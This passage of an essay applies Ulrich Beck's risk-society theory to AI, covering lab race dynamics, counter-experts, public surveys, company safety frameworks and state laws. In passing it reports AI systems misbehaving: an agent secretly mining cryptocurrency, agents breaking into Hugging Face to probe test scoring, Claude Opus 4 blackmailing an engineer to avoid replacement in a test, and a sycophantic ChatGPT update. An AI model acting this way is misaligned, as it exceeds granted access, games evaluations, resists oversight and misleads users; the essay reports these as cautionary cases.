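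The calculation assumes that the gain comes before any catastrophe, as salaries and share sales usually do. If developers were paid only if the world survived, the gain would be worth 5 × 3.1 per cent, or about 0.16, and even a developer who was one of five would stop.

Their decision also depends on how many of the others proceed, and on how much there is to gain:

| Other developers who proceed | Risk removed by stopping | Choice if the gain is 5 | Choice if the gain is 30 |
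|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 points | Stop | Stop |
| One | 25 points | Stop | Proceed |
| Two | 12.5 points | Stop | Proceed |
| Three | 6.3 points | Stop | Proceed |
| Four | 3.1 points | Proceed | Proceed |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by proceeding whatever the others do. The developers in the table are in a more hopeful position, which game theorists call an assurance game, because each would rather stop if all the others did. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join, and he said "I think so." That is easy to say while nobody else is pausing, but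 if he meant it, his preference fits an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

If the gain is 5, a single developer that stops can end the race. The remaining four would each remove 6.3 points of risk by stopping, so they would stop too. The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* similarly objects that the usual case against pausing alone ignores many of a pause's possible effects. But if the gain is 30, one holdout is enough to keep everyone going. The holdout might not believe in the danger. A developer that thinks its own system carries a 2 per cent risk will proceed even if it is alone, because it expects to lose 2 and gain 5.

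Anthropic's conduct fits this arithmetic fairly well. The company once pledged to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research, but later dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also says in its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that pausing alone could make the world less safe because the least careful developers would set the pace.

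Yet Anthropic did slow down a little in late 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pre-training, the first big stage of building its next model, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. A developer gives up far less by delaying briefly than by stopping, and if it gives up less than 3, it should wait even if its four rivals do not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China.

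A danger that does not restrain any one developer can still make all of them want a common rule, much as Beck expected smog to win over the spa towns. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another that September. Martin doubts in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that much will follow, given the companies' competing incentives. There is some reason for doubt, since New York legislator Alex Bores, cited in Axios's September article, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

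### Smaller harms that did come back

Developers can learn from smaller accidents because they survive them. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers connected with Alibaba, describes one involving an AI agent called ROME. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection from the researchers' servers to an outside computer and used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The researchers were paying for those processors, and whether it happened to them again did not depend on any rival's behaviour, so they had good reason to fix the problem. They responded by adding safety training.

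OpenAI had a similar reason to act after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. This is probably the clearest case so far of the boomerang effect changing a leading developer's behavior. The effect hit one company, which knew its own agents were the cause and could prevent a repeat by itself.

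Customers can also quickly make a harm rebound on the company that caused it. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of the complaints. A loss of trust does not always have this effect. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Six days later, the American defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to 200 million dollars. Officials had presumably settled the terms before the scandal, but they went ahead with the contract after it.

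Unlike smog, which drifts back to the polluter on its own, a lawsuit returns harm to a company only if the law lets the victims or the state sue. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was a record for an American copyright case, but it was less than 1 per cent of the valuation investors had just given the company. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, which introduced parental controls the following month. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in could lead to larger changes. In all these cases, the harm first fell on somebody else. This kind of boomerang depends on liability rules, so it cannot make up for weak ones.

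### The programmers who were not hired

Programmers built AI systems that learned to program. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare workers of different ages. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the fall, but after accounting for shocks to particular companies, the economists found a similar pattern in other occupations exposed to AI.

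This is a boomerang for programming as a profession, but the loss fell on people who had no say in the decision to build the models. A graduate who could not find a first job in 2025 had, at most, written some of the code that the models learned from. The engineers who built the models became more valuable, and that summer Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than 100 million dollars. The graduates' loss therefore gave the people who made the decision very little reason to reconsider it.

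### Smog in Memphis

Many other harms from AI hardly return to their producers at all, which is consistent with the high vulnerability that experts in the Delphi study assigned to the public. One case tests Beck's formula about smog almost literally. In 2024, xAI opened a large data centre in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that help to form smog. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines in the spring of 2025, when the company did not yet have an air permit for any of them. The site is near Boxtown, a poor and mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a good deal of heavy industry. Musk lives in Texas, and few of the people who use xAI's models live anywhere near Boxtown.

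The residents could make the smog a problem for xAI only through lawyers and regulators. In July 2025, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Tests the city commissioned had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the environmental lawyers objected that nobody had measured ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

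## Experts, counter-experts and the public

Both sides in the Memphis dispute used measurements to make their case. In April 2025, the city's mayor said that only 15 of xAI's turbines were running. Environmental lawyers commissioned aerial thermal images of the site, which showed heat coming from at least 33. Residents could complain about the fumes, but they could not tell how many turbines were on. Beck had argued in 1986 that conflicts over modern risks would increasingly set one group of experts against another, while the people exposed to the danger depended on both.

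### Primary and reflexive scientization

In what Beck calls primary scientization, scientists applied their methods to things science had not made, such as infertile soil, infectious disease and inherited custom. They doubted one another's claims within their disciplines but presented the results to everyone else as settled. If a remedy failed, they could ask for more research, so even their mistakes helped science expand. Beck thinks this arrangement lasted into the first half of the twentieth century.

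In reflexive scientization, scientists increasingly study problems that science helped to create, and other scientists dispute what they find. The insecticide DDT began as a solution and became such a problem. The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that it killed insects, and armies and health services then used it against lice and mosquitoes. In 1962, the American biologist Rachel Carson argued in *Silent Spring* that such chemicals were also killing birds and fish. Chemists working for the manufacturers attacked her evidence, and other biologists defended it. Carson was a counter-expert in Beck's sense because she answered scientific claims with scientific evidence rather than with tradition or religion.

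Beck attributes the change to the success of science. As researchers multiplied and specialized, they produced more findings than anyone could survey, and many of these conflicted. "If three scientists get together, fifteen opinions clash," he writes. A minister can settle a policy in advance by choosing which experts to invite, and a company can pay for the argument it needs. As a result, science becomes, in Beck's words, "more and more necessary, but at the same time less and less sufficient". Anyone who wants to win a dispute about risk has to use science, but no single finding is enough to end the dispute.

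He sometimes goes much further and writes that science has lost the truth "as a schoolboy loses his milk money". That can't be right, and his own argument depends on it being false. If measurements of lead and sulphur dioxide were only conventions, people who fell ill would have no better claim than the companies that denied harming them.

### The parents who checked the averages

Some of Beck's counter-experts had no scientific training. In the mid-1980s, parents whose children woke at night gasping with pseudo-croup formed more than 100 groups across West Germany. Scientists told them that nobody had proved a link between the illness and air pollution. The parents began collecting their own data, and Beck says they became "small, private alternative experts".

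The parents discovered that official figures averaged the peaks in heavily polluted neighbourhoods with readings from wooded suburbs. Suppose the air in a street near a power station contains 600 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, and the air beside a wood contains 100. The average is 350, below the West German limit of 400, although children in the street breathe air far above it. The parents replied that their children were "not getting sick from the average value".

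The scientists' doubts had some basis, because croup is usually a viral infection. But Schwartz and colleagues found more cases on days with more dust and nitrogen dioxide in the air (*Air Pollution and Acute Respiratory Illness in Five German Communities*, 1991). The parents may have blamed the wrong gas, but they were probably right to suspect pollution.

Giddens thinks that everyone is now in a milder version of these parents' position. He argues that science worked for about two centuries as a kind of tradition, and lay people took their opinions from experts. They cannot when experts disagree, as they do about red wine. He therefore wants a "dialogic" relationship, in which the public and politicians engage with scientists instead of simply accepting what they say, and suggests that it might have prevented the BSE disaster. The suggestion is rather vague. Few people outside the trade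 knew what was in cattle feed, so most of the public would not have known what to ask. The dialogue would have had to include people who worked in feed mills and slaughterhouses.

### Five predictions

Beck's account implies at least five predictions, each of which could turn out to be false.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People need science more in disputes about risk, but it settles fewer of them | Good evidence ends most disputes, or people settle them without it |
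| Protesters argue with scientific evidence | Protesters argue mainly on other grounds, such as fairness |
| Lay people depend on counter-experts because the hazards are invisible | People find and demonstrate the harm by themselves |
| Companies build up a science of their own to defend their products | Companies publish findings against their own products |
| Claims about risk have social effects whether or not they are valid | Unfounded claims make little difference |

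### The sheep farmers after Chernobyl

Beck and Giddens also argue that the public trusted experts until the experts failed to control the new risks and began to contradict one another openly. Brian Wynne, who had helped introduce Beck's book to English readers, thought this account was wrong. His evidence came from sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills in May 1986.

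In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne describes how the official advice went wrong. Scientists first called the effects negligible. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Its scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government extended it indefinitely. Advisers told farmers to hold on to their lambs because the contamination would soon fall. Farmers who did so ran short of grazing, and some lost compensation because they had not sold in time. The government did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

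The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. Caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating the grass.

The farmers knew little about the chemistry of caesium, but they knew things the scientists needed to know. Scientists tested whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium by spreading it on plots of hillside and fencing sheep in. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

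Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination dated from before Chernobyl. A 1957 reactor fire at the Sellafield nuclear site, close to the worst-affected farms, had spread caesium over much the same hills. Scientists later confirmed the farmers' suspicion, tracing a good part of the caesium to weapons tests and the fire.

Yet the farmers had hardly protested before 1986. In 1957, they poured away contaminated milk for weeks without open hostility. Wynne does not interpret this as trust, because many of them had relatives who worked at Sellafield, and people who depend on an institution have reasons to keep their doubts private. His 1995 essay, published in Spanish as *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?* (2004), extends the argument. It cites a British study of people living near dangerous chemical plants, who would go to the company first for information but trusted it least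 of all possible sources. It also cites evidence that Britons doubted nuclear experts long before those experts disagreed openly in the 1970s. Wynne suggests that Giddens may have the order backwards, and that experts disagree in public because the public is already sceptical.

Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, drew a narrower lesson from the case. They argued that the farmers were experts on sheep and hills without certificates, so the case is a reason to listen to them rather than to the public in general. Wynne (2008) replied that such critics had misread him, because he was also concerned with what an issue means to people, not only with who knows most about it. Collins and Evans seem right about knowledge, since the farmers' experience was good evidence about fences but weak evidence about isotopes. But the scientists had also treated the problem as one of caesium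 levels, while the farmers were concerned with whether they could afford to wait.

Wynne's study weakens Beck's account of trust more than his claim that hazards are invisible, since no farmer could tell by looking whether a lamb was radioactive. Beck also partly anticipated Wynne. He wrote that scientific research on risk lags behind public criticism, and the parents in his example noticed the coughing before any official did.

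AI developers have made mistakes much like the one about the soil. In 2020, Google researchers published a study of an AI system used in Thai clinics to detect diabetic eye disease. The system had been very accurate in the laboratory, but in the clinics it rejected about a fifth of 1,838 photographs as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. The nurses knew about the lighting, and they knew that a rejected photograph could mean a trip to a specialist that some patients would struggle to make. Such knowledge is valuable for dealing with harms that arise in everyday use, but nobody has experience comparable to the farmers' knowledge of the hills when the danger has not yet occurred, as with losing control of a very capable system.

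### What Pew found

Beck's theory suggests that experts will be confident and the public worried. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
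| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Worried more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |

Experts and the public differ greatly in their enthusiasm for AI, but they agree about regulation, and more than half of each group want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Beck described a different conflict, in which experts attribute public fear to a lack of information. He joked that they treat the public like first-year engineering students who would calm down if they learned more.

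Ignorance does not explain the gap well either. The public was less worried than experts about truck drivers. McClain (2026) found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, although they use chatbots more than older people do.

Expert opinion on AI depends on who counts as an expert. Pew's experts had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, so many of them earn their living from AI and may be right that it will benefit them. Pew did not weight their answers, which therefore describe only the people who replied. Sixty per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. A panel of people who study the dangers of AI, such as the 2025 Delphi panel, is much more pessimistic.

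Newer surveys show the public becoming more worried. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited in June 2026 and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, compared with 37 and 18 per cent in 2021. Americans who were mainly concerned already outnumbered those who were mainly excited by two to one before leading researchers began their public quarrel in 2023, which supports Wynne. But most of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was spreading and the quarrel began, and the surveys cannot separate the effects of the two.

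The worry extends beyond the United States. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries. But it stops short of a complete rejection of AI. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* and found that 60 per cent were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, but that people were generally open to AI in healthcare if a human checked its work. The British neighbours of chemical plants had similarly told researchers that the companies were trustworthy as long as somebody watched them closely.

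### When both sides are right

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, shows how science can be necessary but not sufficient. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly labelled 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Its maker replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a given score meant about the same for both groups.

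Both claims can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A are later rearrested, and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool labels 60 people in A as high risk, and 40 of them are rearrested. It labels 24 people in B as high risk, and 16 of them are rearrested. In each group, two-thirds of the people with the label are rearrested, so the label means the same thing for both. But the tool wrongly labels 40 per cent of the people in A who are not rearrested (20 of 50), and only 10 per cent of those in B (8 of 80).

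Statisticians soon proved that when two groups have different rates of rearrest, no imperfect tool can make its label equally reliable for both groups and also make both kinds of error equally common in both. Nobody would have discovered this problem without statistics, but judges and lawmakers still have to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. The case fits Beck's first prediction very well.

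The division between experts and counter-experts fits the dispute about AI catastrophe less neatly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the work behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a reporter in 2024 that such fears were "complete B.S." Bengio led 96 experts in writing the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which records that some experts consider a loss of control implausible and others consider it likely.

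Beck blames such disagreement on too many specialized findings. Among AI researchers it came more from a lack of findings, because they were arguing about systems that did not yet exist. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody can reasonably deny that AI agents sometimes do serious things their developers never intended, but researchers still disagree about how much worse such behavior could get.

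### Reading the chat logs

Protesters against AI do not always need science. The film writers who struck in 2023 argued about pay and credit, and they could see without instruments that a studio might replace them. In Pew's survey, 57 per cent of the public were highly concerned that AI would weaken connections between people, compared with 37 per cent of experts, and the public does not need counter-experts to reveal that danger. Beck's prediction that protesters will use science works for disputes about turbines and possible catastrophes, but poorly for disputes about work and human contact.

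The parents of Adam Raine most resemble the parents in Beck's book. After their son's death, they found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and his father printed more than 3,000 pages of them. In September 2025, he and two other parents testified about chatbots before a US Senate committee. The family could find the evidence without a counter-expert because, unlike evidence of sulphur dioxide, it was in plain English.

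But they could read only one person's conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No parent or independent scientist could have made this estimate, because OpenAI holds the records. The German parents could at least compare official readings from different neighbourhoods. With AI, people may be able to recognize a single harm themselves but still depend on the company to learn how common it is.

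### Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

Beck expected accused industries to defend themselves with "counter-science", as the makers of DDT did. AI companies only partly fit this prediction. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in a fictional test, its new model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to stop him from replacing it. A company that used research only to reassure people would not have published this. But Anthropic chose both the test and what to report. Nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025), so companies usually know the most about the systems that outsiders want to check.

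Independent evaluators try to reduce this advantage. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems. Hugging Face had thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, but in an August 2026 report METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. This counter-expertise is useful because the two goals require different precautions. However, METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents, unlike Carson's allies, who could collect dead birds without asking a chemical company.

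That autumn, contact with METR became part of a dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. On 8 October, the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

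In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also feared that the affair had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

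The public evidence does not show who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. The accounts are also partly compatible, since somebody can break a confidentiality rule while doing an assigned job in good faith. But on either account, OpenAI decided what its checkers could learn and punished people for how they passed information on. Beck worried that companies would buy experts, but he paid less attention to counter-experts who cannot begin work until the company gives them access.

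### Forecasts that changed behaviour

Beck writes that the social effect of a claim about risk does not depend on whether the claim is scientifically valid. He argues that once people blame an industry, its sales can fall whatever the evidence. His example of the dying forests supports this better than he could have known in 1986. Public alarm helped to push West Germany into requiring filters on large coal-fired power stations, which greatly reduced their sulphur emissions. The forests did not die, and researchers have disagreed about whether the filters saved them or the forecasts were wrong, but the air became cleaner in either case.

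In 2016, Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists could within five years. In a survey of 484 British medical students published in 2020, about half said AI had made them less likely to consider radiology. Yet in 2025, American hospitals were still struggling to find enough radiologists, and Hinton admitted he had spoken too broadly.

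So a mistaken forecast can change people's careers. But Beck's wording is too strong. The students took the forecast seriously partly because Hinton was right about so much else. People respond to claims that seem credible, and evidence affects credibility, even if it often comes too late to prevent the first reaction.

### Warnings from the makers

Beck did not foresee that many of the loudest warnings would come from the people building the technology. In *Risk Society*, those who develop a technology "always fight shy of risks" and are shocked when harm appears, while outside critics raise the alarm. Neither the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction nor the employees who asked for ways to slow AI research fit this description.

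Beck could have found counterexamples at the time. In 1974, American biologists who had learned to splice genes asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. But most of these biologists worked at universities, whereas AI executives are warning about products their own companies sell.

One reason is that people feared advanced AI before the products existed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in part because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety, and then built a competitor. Beck's theory can partly explain this, since he noticed that scientists turn criticism of their work into "the motor of expansion", for example by opening new fields of research on the harms. But he did not expect people who saw a technology as dangerous to found companies to build it more carefully.

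AI companies are also more willing to discuss future catastrophes than harms for which they might have to pay now. When the Raine family sued, OpenAI's lawyers replied in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. This reply is much closer to the behavior of the defensive industry in Beck's book. Even sincere executives have good legal reasons to talk about the two kinds of harm differently, though some critics dismiss the warnings about catastrophe as hype.

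Some counter-experts argue that the danger is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades because businesses adapted to it slowly. They expect the same delay to give people time to keep control of AI, and they oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies. Their argument is mainly about how fast organizations can put AI to use, so rapid progress in the laboratories doesn't refute it by itself. The argument would be much weaker if AI systems could do harm before they were widely adopted, as the agents at OpenAI did.

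As a rough rule, a worried citizen in the environmental conflicts Beck studied could believe independent critics over the industry. That rule fails for AI because both sides of the argument include people who have worked for AI companies and people who have criticized them. But Beck's remark about ministers who choose their experts in advance readily applies, since a government can invite Hinton if it wants strict rules for AI or LeCun if it does not.

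## Subpolitics and decisions made by technology firms

Even when a government chooses its experts carefully, a company may already have made the decision. In the last chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck argues that unelected firms, laboratories and professions now change how people live more than parliaments do. He calls this subpolitics. The prefix means that the decisions are made beneath the official political system, not that they matter less.

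### "Progress replaces voting"

Beck starts from two roles that people had in industrial society. As citizens, they voted and expected the state to act only with their consent, while as investors, employees and inventors they pursued private interests, which everyone treated as non-political. Voters accepted this arrangement because they believed new technology would make them better off. Beck writes that "progress replaces voting" because this belief led them to agree in advance to changes that nobody had described to them.

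Beck's extreme case is medicine, particularly in vitro fertilization. More than 70 babies had been born this way by 1982 and more than 600 by early 1984, while expert commissions were still writing reports on the possible consequences. (The English edition gives these as German figures, but Germany's first such baby was born only in April 1982, so they are probably worldwide totals.) Clinics changed the meaning of parenthood as part of their normal work, whereas a government that did so without asking parliament would have caused a scandal.

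Beck traces this freedom to doctors' joint control of medical research, the training of new doctors, and the clinics that apply the results. Most occupations lack control of at least one of these. Nurses do not direct research, and engineers apply their research under an employer's rules. The leading AI companies are close to the clinic's position because they do the research and run the resulting models on their own computers. They are freer than doctors in one respect, since no professional body can take away an AI developer's licence.

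But a parliament that acts late can still have considerable power. The German parliament eventually regulated the clinics through the Embryo Protection Act of 1990, which banned egg donation and the creation of embryos for research, and doctors had to obey it.

### Why parliaments arrive late

A company keeps its plans secret because competitors could copy them, so politicians usually learn of a technology after the company has invested in it. By then, objecting puts capital and jobs at risk. The side effects are hard to assess in advance, and a law takes years to pass and longer to work. Beck borrows the political scientist Martin Jänicke's summary that today's problems come from yesterday's investments in the inventions of the day before, and the countermeasures governments take tomorrow may work the day after.

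Companies make decisions about technology without answering for the side effects. Governments have to defend the technology to voters and deal with the damage, even though they did not make those decisions. Beck compares politics in this position to a "publicly financed advertising agency" that promotes the benefits of technology.

Legislators can fall behind technology firms even when they start early. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use and barely covered general-purpose models. Negotiators had to add rules for these models while companies were already selling them.

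Beck opposes requiring parliament to approve every research plan because he thinks it would bring bureaucracy and obstruct science. He also thinks parliaments have lost power partly because people who know their rights can challenge a government in court and in the press, which he sees as a good thing. He proposes strengthening these checks and giving employees a protected right to criticize their own company or profession, which he compares to the right to strike.

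### The Brent Spar boycott

Subpolitics has a second, more hopeful meaning, in which ordinary people act politically without going through parliament. Beck counted citizens' groups, judges and journalists as subpolitical in 1986, but gave them a much larger role in the 1990s. The Brent Spar became one of his favourite examples.

In 1995, Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the Atlantic, and the British government approved the plan. Greenpeace activists occupied the platform, and drivers in Germany and elsewhere boycotted Shell's petrol stations. Shell abandoned the plan on 20 June, the same day that the prime minister, John Major, defended it in the House of Commons.

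The boycott was effective, but it rested partly on Greenpeace's claim about how much oil was left on board, which was greatly overestimated. *Fantasy Themes and Rhetorical Visions in the Brent Spar Crisis* (1998) records that Greenpeace apologized to Shell that September for flawed sampling, and that its reputation stayed high. Shell's studies had found that breaking up the platform on land would be more dangerous for workers than sinking it. Drivers could use the boycott to show Shell that they opposed the sinking, but not to weigh the risk of pollution against the danger to workers.

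Giddens makes this objection in general terms. He agrees with Beck that technological change is "completely outside the democratic system", but denies that politics can move entirely out of parliament. In his view, parliaments, unlike social movements, can reconcile different interests and weigh one risk against another. Beck also wants parliament to protect rights and set general legal conditions, so their disagreement is a narrow one about where people should weigh interests and risks. On the Brent Spar, Giddens has the better argument, although he says of the case only that the company should have planned for disposal before it built the platform.

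The AI industry has had a consumer protest similar to the one over Brent Spar, though smaller. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5. Customers complained, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. GPT-4o was the model that Adam Raine had confided in before his death. The protest was sincere, but people the model had hurt had no particular voice in it.

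### Who may use which model

AI companies decide what to train, when to release it, who may use it, and how dangerous a model must be before they hold it back. They set that threshold in their voluntary safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company still planned a broad release, but would at first limit the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers.

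OpenAI wrote the threshold and chose the response and the testers. Its April 2025 framework also allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic used the same freedom when it dropped its own pledge to stop training. A framework like this can make a company more careful, and outsiders can quote it when the company breaks its word, but the company can still rewrite it.

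In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This is probably a sensible way to help defenders without helping attackers. But Anthropic decides which applicants get access to Mythos, whereas the federal government decides which American laboratories can work with anthrax.

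### The cryptography statement

A recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages private. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

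They told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not tell the public which algorithms are weak, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in July, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, which is probably why the company felt free to publish them.

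On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for everyone to speed up the switch immediately, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that eight technology companies backed the call. The official messages were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a notice in which the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a second notice the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

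The companies also defend the research itself, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Much of this fits Beck's account. Nobody voted on whether companies should build machines that can find such weaknesses, and people whose savings could be affected cannot find out what is weak. Bitcoin's signatures, for example, rest on a kind of mathematics that the statement does not identify as either safe or weak. Secrecy may well be right until most systems have switched, since publishing the methods would help thieves, but it also means the public has to take "no immediate threat" on trust.

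The case also fits Beck's account less well because officials helped choose what the public would learn, rather than being presented with a finished decision by the companies. The White House promoted the companies' statement, and Caputo and colleagues quote the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminding the companies of promises they had made in a "White House Accord". Congress had no visible part in this. Beck mentions critics who thought power had passed from parliament into a grey area where officials and organized interests settle matters between themselves. He considered that picture too narrow, but it describes the cryptography case better than his own does.

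### What three states took back

American states have since passed laws on the most advanced AI, which apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These laws are not what one would expect from Beck's account, in which parliaments steadily lose power.

| Law | What it takes back from companies | What it leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | They must publish a safety framework, follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | What the framework permits, and whether to release a model |
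| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | They must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to a million dollars for a first violation | Much the same decisions as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | They must submit to independent audits every year from 2028 | What to train and when to release it |

SB 53 lets California fine a company up to a million dollars per violation for ignoring its own framework. Before 2026, such a company risked mainly embarrassment. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. A company may still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model trained more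 efficiently can fall outside it, however capable it is.

The whistleblower rule comes close to the right to criticism that Beck wanted. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a grave danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It does not mention outside evaluators such as METR, so it may not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

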